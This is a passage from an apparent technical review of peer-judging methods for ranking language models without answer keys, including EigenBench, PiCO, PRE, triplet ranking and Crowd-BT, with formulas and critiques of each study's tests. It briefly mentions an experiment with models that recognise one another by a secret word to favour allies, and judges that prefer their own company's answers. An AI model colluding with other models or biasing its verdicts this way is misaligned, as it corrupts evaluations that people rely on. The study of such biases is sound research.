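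A walk can also use known correct verdicts instead of approval from other judges. *RankJudge* (2026) scores judges on pairs of conversations for which the right verdict is known. The walk goes from a pair to a judge that got it right, then from that judge to a pair that it got wrong. It spends the most time on judges that get hard pairs right and on pairs that strong judges get wrong. This rewards judging skill directly, but it needs an answer key. Pairs that all the judges got right or all got wrong drop out because they don't distinguish between the judges.

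### How EigenBench collects verdicts

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) built a full ranking system for language models on EigenTrust in *EigenBench*, presented at ICLR in 2026. They wanted to rank models by how well each lives up to a set of values, such as kindness or conservatism, for which no answer key exists. They call the written list of criteria a constitution. Under one criterion for kindness, the judge should prefer the response that shows compassion, generosity and goodwill.

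Every model serves as both candidate and judge. For each comparison, two models answer the same prompt, typically a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Another draw picks the judge, which can be one of those two models. The judge writes a separate reflection on each answer, then picks a winner or declares a tie for each criterion in the constitution.

The procedure is double-blind. The candidates don't see the constitution or know that a judge will compare their answers, and the judge doesn't see the candidates' names. This makes it harder for models to favour allies, although Chang and colleagues also tested models that recognise one another by a secret word.

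Each judge sees the two answers in both orders. If it picks one candidate in the first order and the other in the second, both verdicts become ties. If it picks a candidate in one order and declares a tie in the other, both verdicts stay unchanged.

The separate reflections mostly made judges more consistent. In a test of five small models, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the first answer in both orders 42% of the time without the reflections and 24% with them. Claude 3 Haiku's bias toward the second answer fell from 40% to 26%, but GPT-4o Mini picked the first answer in both orders slightly more often. The share of triples in which a judge's preferences formed a cycle fell for every model, from 5–15% to 3–6%. About a fifth of the verdicts were still inconsistent, so the rule that turns contradictions into ties affects a large part of the data.

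Each verdict takes a lot of computation because it requires two answers, two reflections and a final decision, although different comparisons can reuse an answer. The main rankings covered eight models and used about 30,000 verdicts for each constitution.

### Judge lenses and model dispositions

A standard Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate one score that applies to every judge. A single score doesn't suit a trait like kindness, because reasonable judges can disagree about what it means. One judge might value warmth that another sees as flattery.

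EigenBench therefore describes each candidate by a list of numbers, called its disposition, and each judge by a list of the same length, called its lens. To find how strong candidate j looks to judge i, multiply the matching numbers in the two lists and add up the products. The strength s_ij is e raised to the power of that sum. The probability that judge i prefers j to k is

s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik + λ_i × √(s_ij × s_ik))

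The constant λ_i measures how readily judge i declares a tie. The probability of a tie has the same denominator, and its numerator is the last term of that denominator. If λ_i is zero, there are no ties and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry with a separate set of scores for each judge.

Suppose the first number in each list stands for warmth and the second for frankness. Candidate P has the disposition (1, 0) and candidate Q has (0, 1). A judge with the lens (1, 0.2) weights warmth most heavily, so it gives P a strength of e^1, or 2.72, and Q a strength of e^0.2, or 1.22. With no ties, this judge prefers P 69% of the time. A judge with the lens (0.2, 1) prefers Q 69% of the time. With a λ of 1, the first judge would prefer P 47% of the time, prefer Q 21% of the time and declare a tie 32% of the time.

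Fitting the model finds the lenses, dispositions and tie constants that make the observed verdicts most probable. These numbers have no labels, so researchers have to interpret them afterwards. Chang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the personas of 20 historical figures and had the personas judge one another's kindness. The lenses fell roughly along a line from those of secular figures, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to those of religious ones, such as Pope Francis. The panel judged the Martin Luther King persona the kindest.

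If each list has only one number, all the judges interpret the constitution in the same way and differ only in how strongly they respond to it, so the lens works like a discrimination parameter. If each list has as many numbers as there are models, each judge can have its own independent set of scores. Chang and colleagues tried several lengths and kept the one that gave the best predictions of verdicts left out of the fit, often the longest. The length made little difference for small panels. In a run with 37 models, the predictions improved until the lists had about 30 numbers.

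### From lenses to judge weights

The next step turns the strengths into a trust matrix. Imagine that judge i sees the answers of all N models to one question and has to name the best. T_ij is the probability that it names candidate j, with any tie for first place split at random between the two:

T_ij = (s_ij + ½ λ_i × sum over k ≠ j of √(s_ij × s_ik)) / (the same expression summed over all candidates)

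Ties make a judge's approval more even. If three candidates have strengths 4, 1 and 1 for a judge that never declares a tie, the judge's row is 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. With λ_i = 1, the row becomes 0.55, 0.23 and 0.23.

In EigenBench, a judge that hardly distinguishes between the candidates has an almost flat row in the trust matrix, so it moves all their scores by nearly the same amount. A judge with sharp preferences has more influence on the order, even if both judges have the same weight. The same would happen with a plain average of the rows. This improves the ranking only if the decisive judges are also accurate.

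EigenBench then computes the trust scores t by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix, as in EigenTrust. Every entry of the matrix is above zero, so the scores are unique without teleportation. They serve as both the final ranking and the judge weights, on the premise that models which fit the constitution better are also better at judging how well responses fit it.

Chang and colleagues also interpret t_j as the share of the time that model j would serve as judge in the long run if the models took turns. Each judge would read all the models' answers to a question and appoint the model with the best answer as the next judge.

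For display, the scores become Elo ratings:

Elo_j = 1500 + 400 × log10(N × t_j)

A model with average trust, 1/N, gets a score of 1500, and doubling its trust adds 120 points. Converting the scores back to trust shows how unequal the judge weights were. On kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick lowest at 1435, so their weights were about 17% and 9%, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Moving about 10% of the total weight from the top three models to the other five would have made all eight equal.

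With weights this close to equal, no single judge can decide the ranking, so they are less risky than Peer Rank's, which gave GPT-4 almost half the total. They also leave less room for improvement over equal weighting.

### The GPQA test

Chang and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The questions have known answers, so they could check the ranking against each model's accuracy, which they took from an online leaderboard.

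Fifteen models answered the questions. A judge then saw two models' answer choices and picked one, without access to the correct answer. If both models had chosen the same letter, the comparison counted as a tie. The rest of the calculation was the same as for kindness, but without a constitution.

The ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with the one based on accuracy, which means that 12 of the 105 pairs of models were in the wrong order. A random ranking would match the accuracy ranking that closely only about once in 200,000 tries. Five of the 12 misordered pairs included Kimi K2, which was third in accuracy but eighth in this ranking.

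| Candidate | GPQA accuracy | Trust score | Place by trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 0.0737 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 0.0681 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 0.0758 | 1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 40.2% | 0.0531 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.8% | 0.0481 | 15 |

This is good evidence that models can rank one another on a subject without an answer key, but weak evidence that weighting the judges helps, because the weights were nearly equal. The trust scores ranged from 0.048 to 0.076, and an equal share would be 0.067. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 30.8% of the questions correctly, when guessing would score about 25%, but it had almost two thirds of the weight of the highest-ranked judge.

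Moving 4.5% of the total weight between judges would have made all fifteen weights equal, which limits how much the weighting could have changed any candidate's score. If the highest and lowest trust scores that judges gave a candidate differed by 0.04, switching to equal weights would change the candidate's overall score by at most 0.0018. Several neighbours in the ranking are closer together than that, so a few could have changed places, but the broad order from strong to weak models can't have depended on the weights.

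The design probably explains some of the closeness, because every judge recorded a tie whenever two models agreed on an answer, and ties make the trust matrix more uniform. The verdicts may also measure how popular a model's answers are rather than how well it judges, since a judge choosing between answers B and C will presumably pick the one it would have given itself. If so, ranking the models by how often they gave the most common answer might produce much the same order.

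### The human test

In the second test, the researchers checked whether model judges assess kindness roughly as people do. Seven people, including some of the study's authors, compared answers from the eight models using the same eight criteria. Each person judged answers to about 50 AskReddit questions and gave about 400 verdicts. For each person and each of the eight model judges, the researchers fitted a separate ranking model to the verdicts, with a single score for each candidate, and turned the scores into a row of trust values.

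Chang and colleagues compared two judges by adding up the absolute differences between their trust values. This distance is 0 if the judges' rows of trust values are identical and 2 if the rows don't overlap. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. They conclude that models can approximate human judgements about as closely as people approximate one another's.

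The two figures are nearly identical partly because of how the average for people was calculated. The printed average divides by 49, which counts every pairing of the seven people, including each person with themselves at a distance of zero. Dividing by the 42 pairings of different people gives about 0.37, which would mean that people were further from one another, on average, than from the models.

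That looks even better for the models, but the measure favours them in two ways. Each person's row comes from only about 400 verdicts, so it is noisy. The distance between two people includes noise from both rows, while the distance between a person and a model includes less if the model's row comes from more verdicts. The measure also favours judges with mild opinions. If two people lean in opposite directions, a judge with no preferences can be closer to each of them than they are to each other. The seven people did differ widely in how they read the criteria, according to a joint fit of human and model lenses.

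The test also doesn't evaluate the combined ranking. The 0.3130 figure is the average distance between a person and an individual model judge. Its calculation doesn't use the judge weights, so the figure would be the same with EigenTrust or equal weighting.

In a third check, where the answer was known in advance, Chang and colleagues ranked six small models on how loving they were. Llama 3.1 8B came last with 1426. A version trained on a constitution about being loving scored 1573, and one given the constitution only in its prompt scored 1579. No other model scored above 1468. The panel clearly detected the change, but with gaps of more than 100 points, it would probably have done so with equal weights too.

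### The missing comparison with equal weights

None of these tests compares the EigenTrust weights with a plain average. Chang and colleagues prefer the weights because some models may be better judges than others, but they don't measure whether the weights improve the ranking. They could do this without new verdicts by averaging the rows of the existing trust matrix and checking whether the resulting ranking or the EigenTrust ranking is closer to the GPQA accuracies or the human votes.

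Later work hasn't filled this gap. Chang and colleagues' slides for ICLR 2026 repeat the human and GPQA tests. They also propose having models judge candidates directly instead of in pairs, so that the amount of judging would grow with the square of the number of models instead of the cube. This would make larger panels practical but wouldn't show whether the weights help. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a follow-up study, uses EigenBench to measure how training a model on one constitution affects its scores on others.

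ValueArena (2026), a public leaderboard built on EigenBench, changes how judges are weighted but doesn't test the new weighting against equal votes. Its trust matrix depends on how often a judge agrees with the fitted ranking in cases where another judge would disagree. Judges therefore gain weight by agreeing with the panel, rather than by ranking well as candidates, as in the original EigenBench. ValueArena also adds teleportation to all judges with equal probability.

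According to the leaderboard's documentation, down-weighting unreliable judges doesn't remove a bias that the whole pool shares, and the error margins are too narrow when there are few scenarios. The margins come from resampling individual verdicts, so they don't account for how much the scores would change with different scenarios.

### How stable the scores are

A new model in the panel is both another candidate and another judge. To see how much this matters, Chang and colleagues started with four models and added Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or both. They kept the average trust of the original four fixed so that their ratings remained comparable:

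| Candidate | Original four | With both Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1564 | 1574 |
| Grok 4 | 1501 | 1478 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1482 | 1487 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1424 | 1428 |

Most ratings moved by ten points or less, but Grok 4 lost 23 and fell behind GPT-4.1. The researchers describe the scores as relatively stable, which is fair for the ratings but less true of the order, since one of the six pairs among the original models changed places.

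EigenBench should still handle a new weak model better than Peer Rank, where such a model can sharply change the old judges' weights. If there are no ties, adding a candidate to EigenBench's trust matrix reduces an existing judge's trust in every old candidate by the same proportion. The judge's relative trust in the old candidates therefore stays the same, and most of the change comes from the new model's own verdicts.

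The choice of questions had a larger effect. Five models judged one another's kindness on AskReddit questions, on moral dilemmas about AI and on ordinary user requests from the OpenAssistant data set. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first each time, but Grok 4 rose from fourth place on AskReddit (1468) to second on OpenAssistant (1559), while GPT-4.1 fell from 1478 to 1403 and came last. The Spearman correlation between those two rankings is only 0.5. Chang and colleagues call the ratings relatively consistent across the data sets, but a difference this large would matter to anyone choosing a model from the ranking, and no weighting of judges can correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

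Rewording the constitution made less difference. Five models each wrote a constitution for conservatism from the same ten principles by the philosopher Russell Kirk. Across the five versions, each model's rating had a standard deviation of at most 16 points, and judges' scores showed no apparent bias towards the model that had written the constitution.

EigenBench also measures how much the trust scores depend on the number of verdicts. The paper compares scores from two separate samples of equal size, drawn from 140,000 verdicts on 37 models. The difference shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes nearly four times as many verdicts. At 70,000 verdicts per sample, the fitted curve gives a total difference of about 0.03 across all 37 models. Both samples came from the same judges and the same pool of questions, so the comparison measures random noise but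 not the larger effect of changing the questions.

### Mixing in human judges

EigenBench can also use teleportation to bring people into the panel. People act only as judges, so they have a row of trust values but no score of their own. At each step, the walk has a chosen probability of using a particular person's row instead of the current model judge's. If that probability is p and there is one person, with trust values h_j, the scores satisfy

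t_j = (1 − p) × (sum over i of t_i × T_ij) + p × h_j

With p = 0, the ranking comes from the models alone, and with p = 1 it is the person's own. Several people can each have their own probability. This resembles the pre-trusted users in EigenTrust, since it puts some of the weight outside the group being ranked.

A person's influence is larger than p suggests. Suppose someone joins the three-judge example and gives candidates A, B and C trust of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, with p = 0.3. Blending 70% of the old scores with 30% of the person's would raise C's score from 0.16 to 0.26, but the formula raises it to 0.29. The score rises further because the person's approval also gives more weight to judge C, which favours its own answers.

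This could help if the person is right that C is the best candidate and C is also a good judge. If C only writes answers that people like, its extra weight as a judge adds error to the ranking.

Chang and colleagues tried the method with six models and two people, over a range of probabilities for each person. The scores from the models alone mostly fell between the two people's scores. This fits the finding that people differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the models, but two people are too few to show how a wider public would rank the candidates. The experiment also doesn't settle how large p should be. A high value gives people more control but requires enough human verdicts to estimate their trust values well, and anyone with those verdicts could rank the candidates from them directly.

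## Weights found by optimisation, elimination or a qualifying test

Peer Rank and EigenBench use a fixed formula to compute a judge's weight from its standing as a candidate. PiCO optimises the weights and removes the weakest judges as it does so. Triplet ranking takes three models at a time to find the worst. PRE admits only judges that pass an exam marked against human verdicts, so it uses a small number of human labels to choose judges rather than to rank candidates.

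### PiCO's objective

PiCO shares Peer Rank's premise that better models are better judges, but uses it as a target for an optimiser. Every model answers every question. For each pair of answers, five randomly chosen models pick the better one or declare a tie, and no model judges its own answers. Judge i has a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and a candidate's score is the total weight of the verdicts in its favour:

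G_j = sum of w_i over all verdicts in which judge i prefers candidate j

The optimiser adjusts the weights to maximise their Pearson correlation with the scores. This correlation is 1 if plotting each model's weight against its score gives a rising straight line, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

The algorithm starts with random weights. It computes the scores and adjusts the weights to raise the correlation, repeating both steps until the weights stop changing. It then removes the lowest-scoring model from the judges, but keeps it in the ranking, and optimises again. It repeats this process until it has removed 60% of the judges. Ning and colleagues chose that figure without human labels, because the optimiser's average loss was lowest with nine of their fifteen judges removed.

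Leaving out self-votes prevents one judge from getting all the weight. If a judge had nearly all of it, the other judges' verdicts on its answers would count for almost nothing, so its score would be close to zero and the correlation would be poor. PiCO can also never give judges equal weights, because a correlation is undefined when one of the lists doesn't vary. It has to give some judges more weight than others, even if all are equally good.

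### How a wrong ranking can satisfy the objective

The objective contains no human verdicts, so it can favour a ranking that people would disagree with. Suppose one company makes models A1 and A2, another makes B1 and B2, and people prefer the A models. Suppose also that every judge prefers its own company's answers to the other company's, and calls a tie between two models from the same company.

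When A1 meets B1, the two available judges are A2 and B2, and they disagree. A1 earns A2's weight and B1 earns B2's. Each model has two matches of this kind, and ties earn nothing, so a model's score is twice the weight of its company's other model. Two sets of weights then do equally well:

| | Weight, first solution | Score | Weight, second solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
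| B1 and B2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The correlation is exactly 1 in both cases, but the second ranking is reversed. The optimiser's random starting point determines which ranking it finds. If it finds the reversed one, removing weak judges would make the mistake permanent, because A1 and A2 would be removed first and the remaining judges would agree about everything.

Ning and colleagues repeated their optimisation 1,000 times from different starting points, and the weights settled each time. Their panel apparently had no split this even. The repeated runs are reassuring about the optimiser, but the weights would also be stable if most judges shared a mistake.

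### PiCO's results

Ning and colleagues tested PiCO on the same 15 models from 2023 on which Peer Rank had beaten equal weighting. The questions came from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, a collection of 805 instructions. The table adds PiCO and a single judge to the earlier counts of pairs, out of 105, in the wrong order relative to the human ranking:

| Questions | Equal weighting | Peer Rank | PiCO | GPT-3.5 as the only judge |
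|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 24 | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| MT-Bench | 22 | 17 | 14.5 | 12 |
| AlpacaEval | 22 | 19 | 17 | 16 |

Averaged over four runs, PiCO beat both equal weighting and Peer Rank on all three sets, but GPT-3.5 as the only judge did slightly better. Ning and colleagues present PiCO as a way to come close to the best judge without knowing which one it is. That would be useful with a panel of unknown models, but GPT-3.5 was the obvious choice from this panel in 2023.

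PiCO also didn't identify GPT-3.5 as the best judge. On both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, it ranked GPT-3.5 fifth and WizardLM-13B first, although WizardLM-13B put 17 pairs in the wrong order on each set when it was the only judge.

Ning and colleagues also report permutation entropy, which measures how much the order varies as a window of three places slides along the ranking. Lower is supposed to be better, but a completely reversed ranking has the same order in every window, so it gets the same perfect score of 0 as a correct one. The pair counts and rank correlations are more reliable.

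It is unclear how much of PiCO's gain comes from the weights. In a preliminary test, Ning and colleagues set the weights by hand, from 1 for the best model in the human ranking down to 0 for the worst. Although these weights were based on the human ranking itself, they raised Kendall's correlation by only 0.01 or 0.02 over equal weighting, which is at most one more correctly ordered pair of models. Full PiCO gained between 5 and 12 pairs.

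The likely explanation is that PiCO removes judges altogether. Weights that fall evenly from 1 to 0 across fifteen judges still give the bottom nine about a third of the total, and most of the weak models on this panel were very poor judges. On Chatbot Arena, for example, Dolly-12B put 71 of the 105 pairs in the wrong order, which is worse than guessing. The natural comparison would be to give equal votes to the few judges that remained.

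The researchers also argue that the learned weights reduce bias. They measure how much more often model i beats model j when i is the judge than when j is, and show that this gap shrinks when they multiply each win rate by the judge's weight. But giving both judges a weight of 0.1 would shrink the gap by 90% whatever their verdicts, so a smaller gap doesn't show that the combined ranking is less biased.

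### A test on newer models

*UPME* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) applied PiCO's idea to six models that can read images, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are newer than PiCO's panel but well behind current ones. One model writes a question about an image, two others answer it, and the first compares their answers. The reference is each model's score on a benchmark with questions and answers that people wrote.

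This method minimises the average squared difference between each model's weight and its score. As written, it can reach zero error by setting every weight to zero, which makes every score zero and gives no ranking. The working version presumably rescales the weights or stops earlier.

On MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at the image, UPME's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.972 with the reference, compared with 0.864 for Peer Rank and 0.757 for an equal majority vote. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the correlations were 0.886, 0.694 and 0.524.

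These gains reflect both the weighting and a change in how UPME scores answers. Judges rate each answer's visual understanding as well as its correctness, and a separate program measures how well the text matches the image. When answers were scored on correctness alone, UPME's correlation was 0.771 on MMStar, against 0.714 for plain peer review in the same comparison, and 0.657 against 0.600 on ScienceQA. Both rises are 0.057, which is what correcting a single swap between neighbours would give in a ranking of six models. Weighting may therefore have fixed one swap on each benchmark, with the new scoring rules producing the rest of the gains.

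### Finding the worst of three

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on the idea that an expert and a fairly knowledgeable person can both recognise a novice. Each of three models judges the other two. If two of them agree that the third is worse, it is ranked last.

The judge doesn't have to read the answers. In the tests on news summaries, a model's vote went to the candidate whose summary shared more two-word sequences with the model's own summary. These votes take very little computation, but they favour summaries that resemble the judge's.

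The greedy version starts with three models and repeatedly replaces the worst with the next one until every model has been compared. The two models left take the top two places in random order. The procedure then repeats with the unranked models, and the model in first place decides the order of each new pair. The number of triplets grows with the square of the number of models. No judge has extra weight.

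The full version uses every possible triplet, so the number grows with the cube. It also gives each judge a reputation, which starts at 1. For candidates i and j, the algorithm adds up the reputations of the judges that prefer i and compares the total with that of the judges that prefer j. The larger total wins. Each model's new reputation is the share of the other models that it beats:

r_i = (number of models that i beats) / (N − 1)

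The algorithm then repeats the votes with the new reputations until they stop changing, and the final reputations give the ranking.

This rule ignores the size of the gaps between models. If five models are ranked without ties or cycles, their reputations are always 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, even if the first four are almost level. As in Peer Rank, the last-placed model loses its vote. The weights that Ning and colleagues set by hand were also evenly spaced, and they were hardly better than equal votes.

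Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, criticise the greedy version for ignoring differences between judges. They call the reputations in the full version heuristic because these are not based on a model of how judges produce their verdicts, and so have no valid margins of error.

### When the worst model is found

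Dhurandhar and colleagues prove a condition under which a triplet gives the right answer. Suppose models i, j and k answer shares a_i > a_j > a_k of the questions correctly, and no two models ever give the same wrong answer. Both i and j will vote against k if

a_k < a_i + a_j − 1

The right-hand side is the smallest possible overlap between the correct answers of i and j. If i and j are right on 90% and 80% of the questions, they must agree on at least 70%. Model k can agree with either of them on at most a fraction a_k of the questions, so it loses both votes if it is right on less than 70%. If two models can share wrong answers on up to a fraction m of the questions, this threshold falls by m.

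The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's example, the three models are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. The limit is exactly 40%, so the weakest model doesn't satisfy the condition, but the other two still vote it out.

If each triplet satisfies the condition, the greedy version ranks all the models correctly, except that the top two may be swapped. Dhurandhar and colleagues have no such proof for the full version.

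Shared wrong answers are the main danger. On yes/no questions, two models that are both wrong always agree. If their mistakes are independent, a judge that is right 40% of the time agrees with a candidate that is right 80% of the time on 44% of questions (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2). It agrees with a candidate that is right 30% of the time on 54%, so it votes for the worse candidate. The same is true of any judge that is right less than half the time.

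The researchers saw this failure in simulated multiple-choice tests with 25 models, where rankings were very poor when questions had few possible answers. The simulation was harsh because the best model was right only 50% of the time, so with two options, all the other judges would tend to favour the worse candidate. Long answers can be wrong in more ways, so models are less likely to make the same mistake unless they have learned the same misconception.

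### Triplet results

The largest test ranked 40 models on news summaries, using their answers to 3,000 articles in each of two data sets. Dhurandhar and colleagues measured success by rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings, emphasises the top places and equals 1 if the rankings are identical. The full version scored 0.889 and 0.879 on the two sets, and the greedy version 0.885 and 0.871. A simpler method, which treats the most common word pairs across all the answers as the correct summary, scored 0.805 and 0.788.

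The reputations made little difference here. The full version's lead over the greedy one was less than 0.01, while scores varied between trials with a standard deviation of at least 0.05. The lead was larger in the simulated multiple-choice tests, 0.832 against 0.723 when the best model was right half the time, but the full version also uses many more triplets. Comparing the full version with a run stopped after its first round, when every judge still has a reputation of 1, would better isolate the effect of the reputations.

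These tests also don't show agreement with people. The "true" ranking of the summarisers came from word overlap with a reference summary, so the method and the "true" ranking used the same kind of measure. Only a small test on moral dialogue used human preferences. Three people chose the best of four models' answers to each of 100 prompts. The full version of the method placed the best and worst models correctly but swapped the middle two.

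### PRE: an exam for judges

*PRE* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) measures judging skill directly instead of inferring it from a model's own answers. A model's skill at judging can differ from its skill at answering. FastChat-T5-3B, a small model near the bottom of a leaderboard based on human votes, agreed with people about news summaries 69% of the time, while Claude-1, second on that leaderboard, agreed 67%.

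For the exam, people rate answers from three models of different quality, and each prospective judge compares the same answers. A judge joins the panel if it agrees with the human preference on more than 60% of pairs. Its weight then depends on p, its rate of agreement:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

A judge that just reaches the pass mark has a weight of about 0.41, while a judge with 80% agreement has a weight of 1.39, enough to outvote three judges at the pass mark. These weights make the panel right as often as possible if the judges' mistakes are independent and the exam measures p accurately.

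An exam result may not apply to another task. In a later study, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 61% of the time on open-ended questions and 81% on dialogue. The formula would give it more than three times as much weight on dialogue as on open-ended questions, so a panel that moves to a new task probably needs a new exam.

Chu and colleagues paid about $1,600 for 15,520 human ratings covering seven models on two tasks. They used most of these ratings to check the results, and an exam needs only a fraction of them. *An Automatic and Cost-Efficient Peer-Review Framework for Language Generation Evaluation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the exam at about $115. The exam costs less because it needs labels for only three models' answers, and the judges then evaluate the other models' answers.

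The ratings were noisy, however. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, was 0.46 for ratings of single answers and 0.30 for direct preferences. Some of the difference between two judges' exam marks may therefore come from noise in the labels.

### What the exam buys

Chu and colleagues compared their panel, PRE, mainly with single judges. In pairwise comparisons, PRE agreed with people 74.4% of the time on summaries and 78.4% on open-ended questions, compared with 73.7% and 78.2% for GPT-4 alone. The gains were larger, up to six points, when judges rated each answer from 1 to 5 instead of comparing two answers.

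They also lowered the pass mark and gave the judges equal weights. Neither change alone had much effect. Accuracy fell noticeably only when every judge took part with an equal vote. Giving equal votes to the judges who pass therefore seems to be enough, at least on this panel.

Chen and colleagues provide the direct comparison with equal weighting, on seven judges and three tasks. The figures are the percentage of pairwise verdicts that matched the human preference:

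| Method | Summaries | Open-ended questions | Dialogue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven judges, equal weighting | 74.0 | 75.4 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Exam with human labels | 74.2 | 78.0 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| Exam without human labels | 74.1 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4 as the only judge | 73.7 | 78.2 | 80.9 | 77.6 |

Using the human-labelled exam gained 3.2 points on average over equal weighting, almost all of it on two of the tasks. Two of the seven judges, Vicuna-7B and ChatGLM3-6B, were barely better than guessing, so there was a lot to gain from excluding them.

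The exam may also have a small unfair advantage. The three models whose answers appear in it were among the seven in the final test, and the number of comparisons suggests that the test included all 21 pairs. If so, the exam had already used three of those pairs to choose the judges.

In Ning and colleagues' study, the exam misordered 15, 17 and 19 pairs on the three question sets. PiCO misordered two or three fewer on each set, although it used no human labels.

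Chen and colleagues' own exam replaces the labels with three checks and costs less than a dollar. A judge has to give the same verdict often enough when the two answers swap places. It has to be more confident about easy pairs than hard ones. It also has to prefer a relevant answer to a well-written one that addresses a slightly different question. The exam still relies partly on human judgement, because the researchers used a leaderboard of human votes to decide which pairs were easy.

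On the open-ended questions, only GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro passed all three checks in the exam. In a weighted vote between two judges, the one with the larger weight decides every disagreement, and the other matters only when the first does not pick a winner. The panel was right 78.21% of the time and GPT-4 alone 78.15%, so on this task the exam probably did little more than select GPT-4.

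## Estimating a judge's reliability inside the ranking model

Peer Rank and PiCO derive a judge's weight from its standing as a candidate, and PRE needs human labels for its exam. A statistical model can avoid both requirements by giving each judge a reliability parameter and estimating it from the verdicts, together with the candidates' scores. The judges can then be people, or models that aren't being ranked.

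Fitting the model requires a formula for how an unreliable judge behaves. Two are common, and they make different assumptions about judges' mistakes.

### Flipped verdicts and blunt judgement

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT for people who compare items online for pay. Let d be the score of candidate i minus the score of candidate j, and let σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), which is the Bradley-Terry probability that i beats j. In Crowd-BT, judge k reports the true preference with probability η_k and the opposite one otherwise:

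P(k prefers i to j) = η_k × σ(d) + (1 − η_k) × σ(−d)

The scaling form instead multiplies the score difference by a number for each judge, the discrimination parameter γ_k:

P(k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k × d)

The parameter comes from the statistics of exams, where it describes how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. In the ranking model, the judge takes the place of the question. Xu and colleagues name as a forerunner a 2016 study by Otani and colleagues, which used such parameters for human judgements of machine translation but relied on comparisons with fixed references.

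The table gives the chance that a judge picks the better candidate at three score differences:

| Judge | d = 0.5 | d = 2 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry judge (η = 1 or γ = 1) | 62% | 88% | 99.8% |
| Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | 57% | 73% | 80% |
| Scaling form, γ = 0.5 | 56% | 73% | 95% |
| Random judge (η = 0.5 or γ = 0) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Contrary judge (η = 0 or γ = −1) | 38% | 12% | 0.2% |

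Both formulas can describe a judge who picks at random or one who tends to reverse the ranking. The formula with γ can also describe a judge who notices only large differences, but Crowd-BT can't. At γ = 0.5, a judge does little better than chance on close pairs but rarely gets an obvious one wrong. In Crowd-BT, a judge with η = 0.8 still gets one in five obvious pairs wrong. Crowd-BT better suits a judge who occasionally clicks the wrong button, however close the pair is.

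Xu and colleagues prefer the scaling form for language models because these judges rarely give deliberately wrong verdicts but vary in how small a difference they can detect. This is reasonable, though Crowd-BT describes position bias better. If a model sometimes picks the first answer regardless of quality, and the order is random, those verdicts are right only half the time, even on obvious pairs.

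### How the parameter becomes a weight

During the fit, each verdict pulls the two scores apart or together. The strength of the pull is the slope of the verdict's log-probability. Let y be 1 if the judge prefers i and 0 if it prefers j. In the scaling form, the log-probability is

y × ln σ(γd) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − σ(γd))

and its slope with respect to i's score is

γ × (y − σ(γd))

The term in brackets is the actual result minus the expected one, as in an Elo update. The discrimination parameter γ multiplies this difference, so it acts as a weight on the judge. Unlike a fixed weight, γ also changes the expected result. A judge with a high γ is more likely to choose the favourite, so the difference is smaller when it does.

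The average square of this slope is the Fisher information, which measures how much one verdict narrows down the score difference:

information = γ² × p × (1 − p), where p = σ(γd)

When two candidates have d = 0.5, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better one 73.1% of the time, so the information is 4 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.786. A judge with γ = 0.5 prefers the better one 56.2% of the time, so the information is 0.25 × 0.562 × 0.438 = 0.062. One verdict from the first judge therefore provides about as much information as 13 from the second.

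The advantage reverses on lopsided pairs. At d = 4, the blunt judge's verdict carries about 20 times as much information as the sharp judge's, because the sharp judge picks the stronger candidate almost every time, which shows who is ahead but not by how much. The two judges are equally informative when d is about 2.2.

In Crowd-BT, a verdict for i has the slope

(2η − 1) × σ(d) × σ(−d) / P(k prefers i to j)

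This is zero for a random judge, whose verdicts have no effect on the fit, and negative for a contrary one. Crowd-BT also discounts upsets much more heavily than the scaling form does. Suppose i is ahead by 6 points and a judge prefers j. The verdict reduces i's score with a slope of 0.48 under the scaling form with γ = 0.5, but only 0.007 under Crowd-BT with η = 0.8, because Crowd-BT attributes almost all such verdicts to a slip. This protects the ranking from careless clicks but makes a badly wrong score slower to correct.

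The same fit sets the judge's own parameter. In the scaling form, the slope with respect to γ_k is the sum, over judge k's verdicts, of

d × (y − σ(γ_k × d))

A judge's reliability parameter, γ, rises if the judge prefers the higher-scored candidate more often than the current value of γ predicts, and verdicts on pairs with wide score gaps count most. So γ measures agreement with the fitted ranking, and Xu and colleagues warn against reading it as objective correctness.

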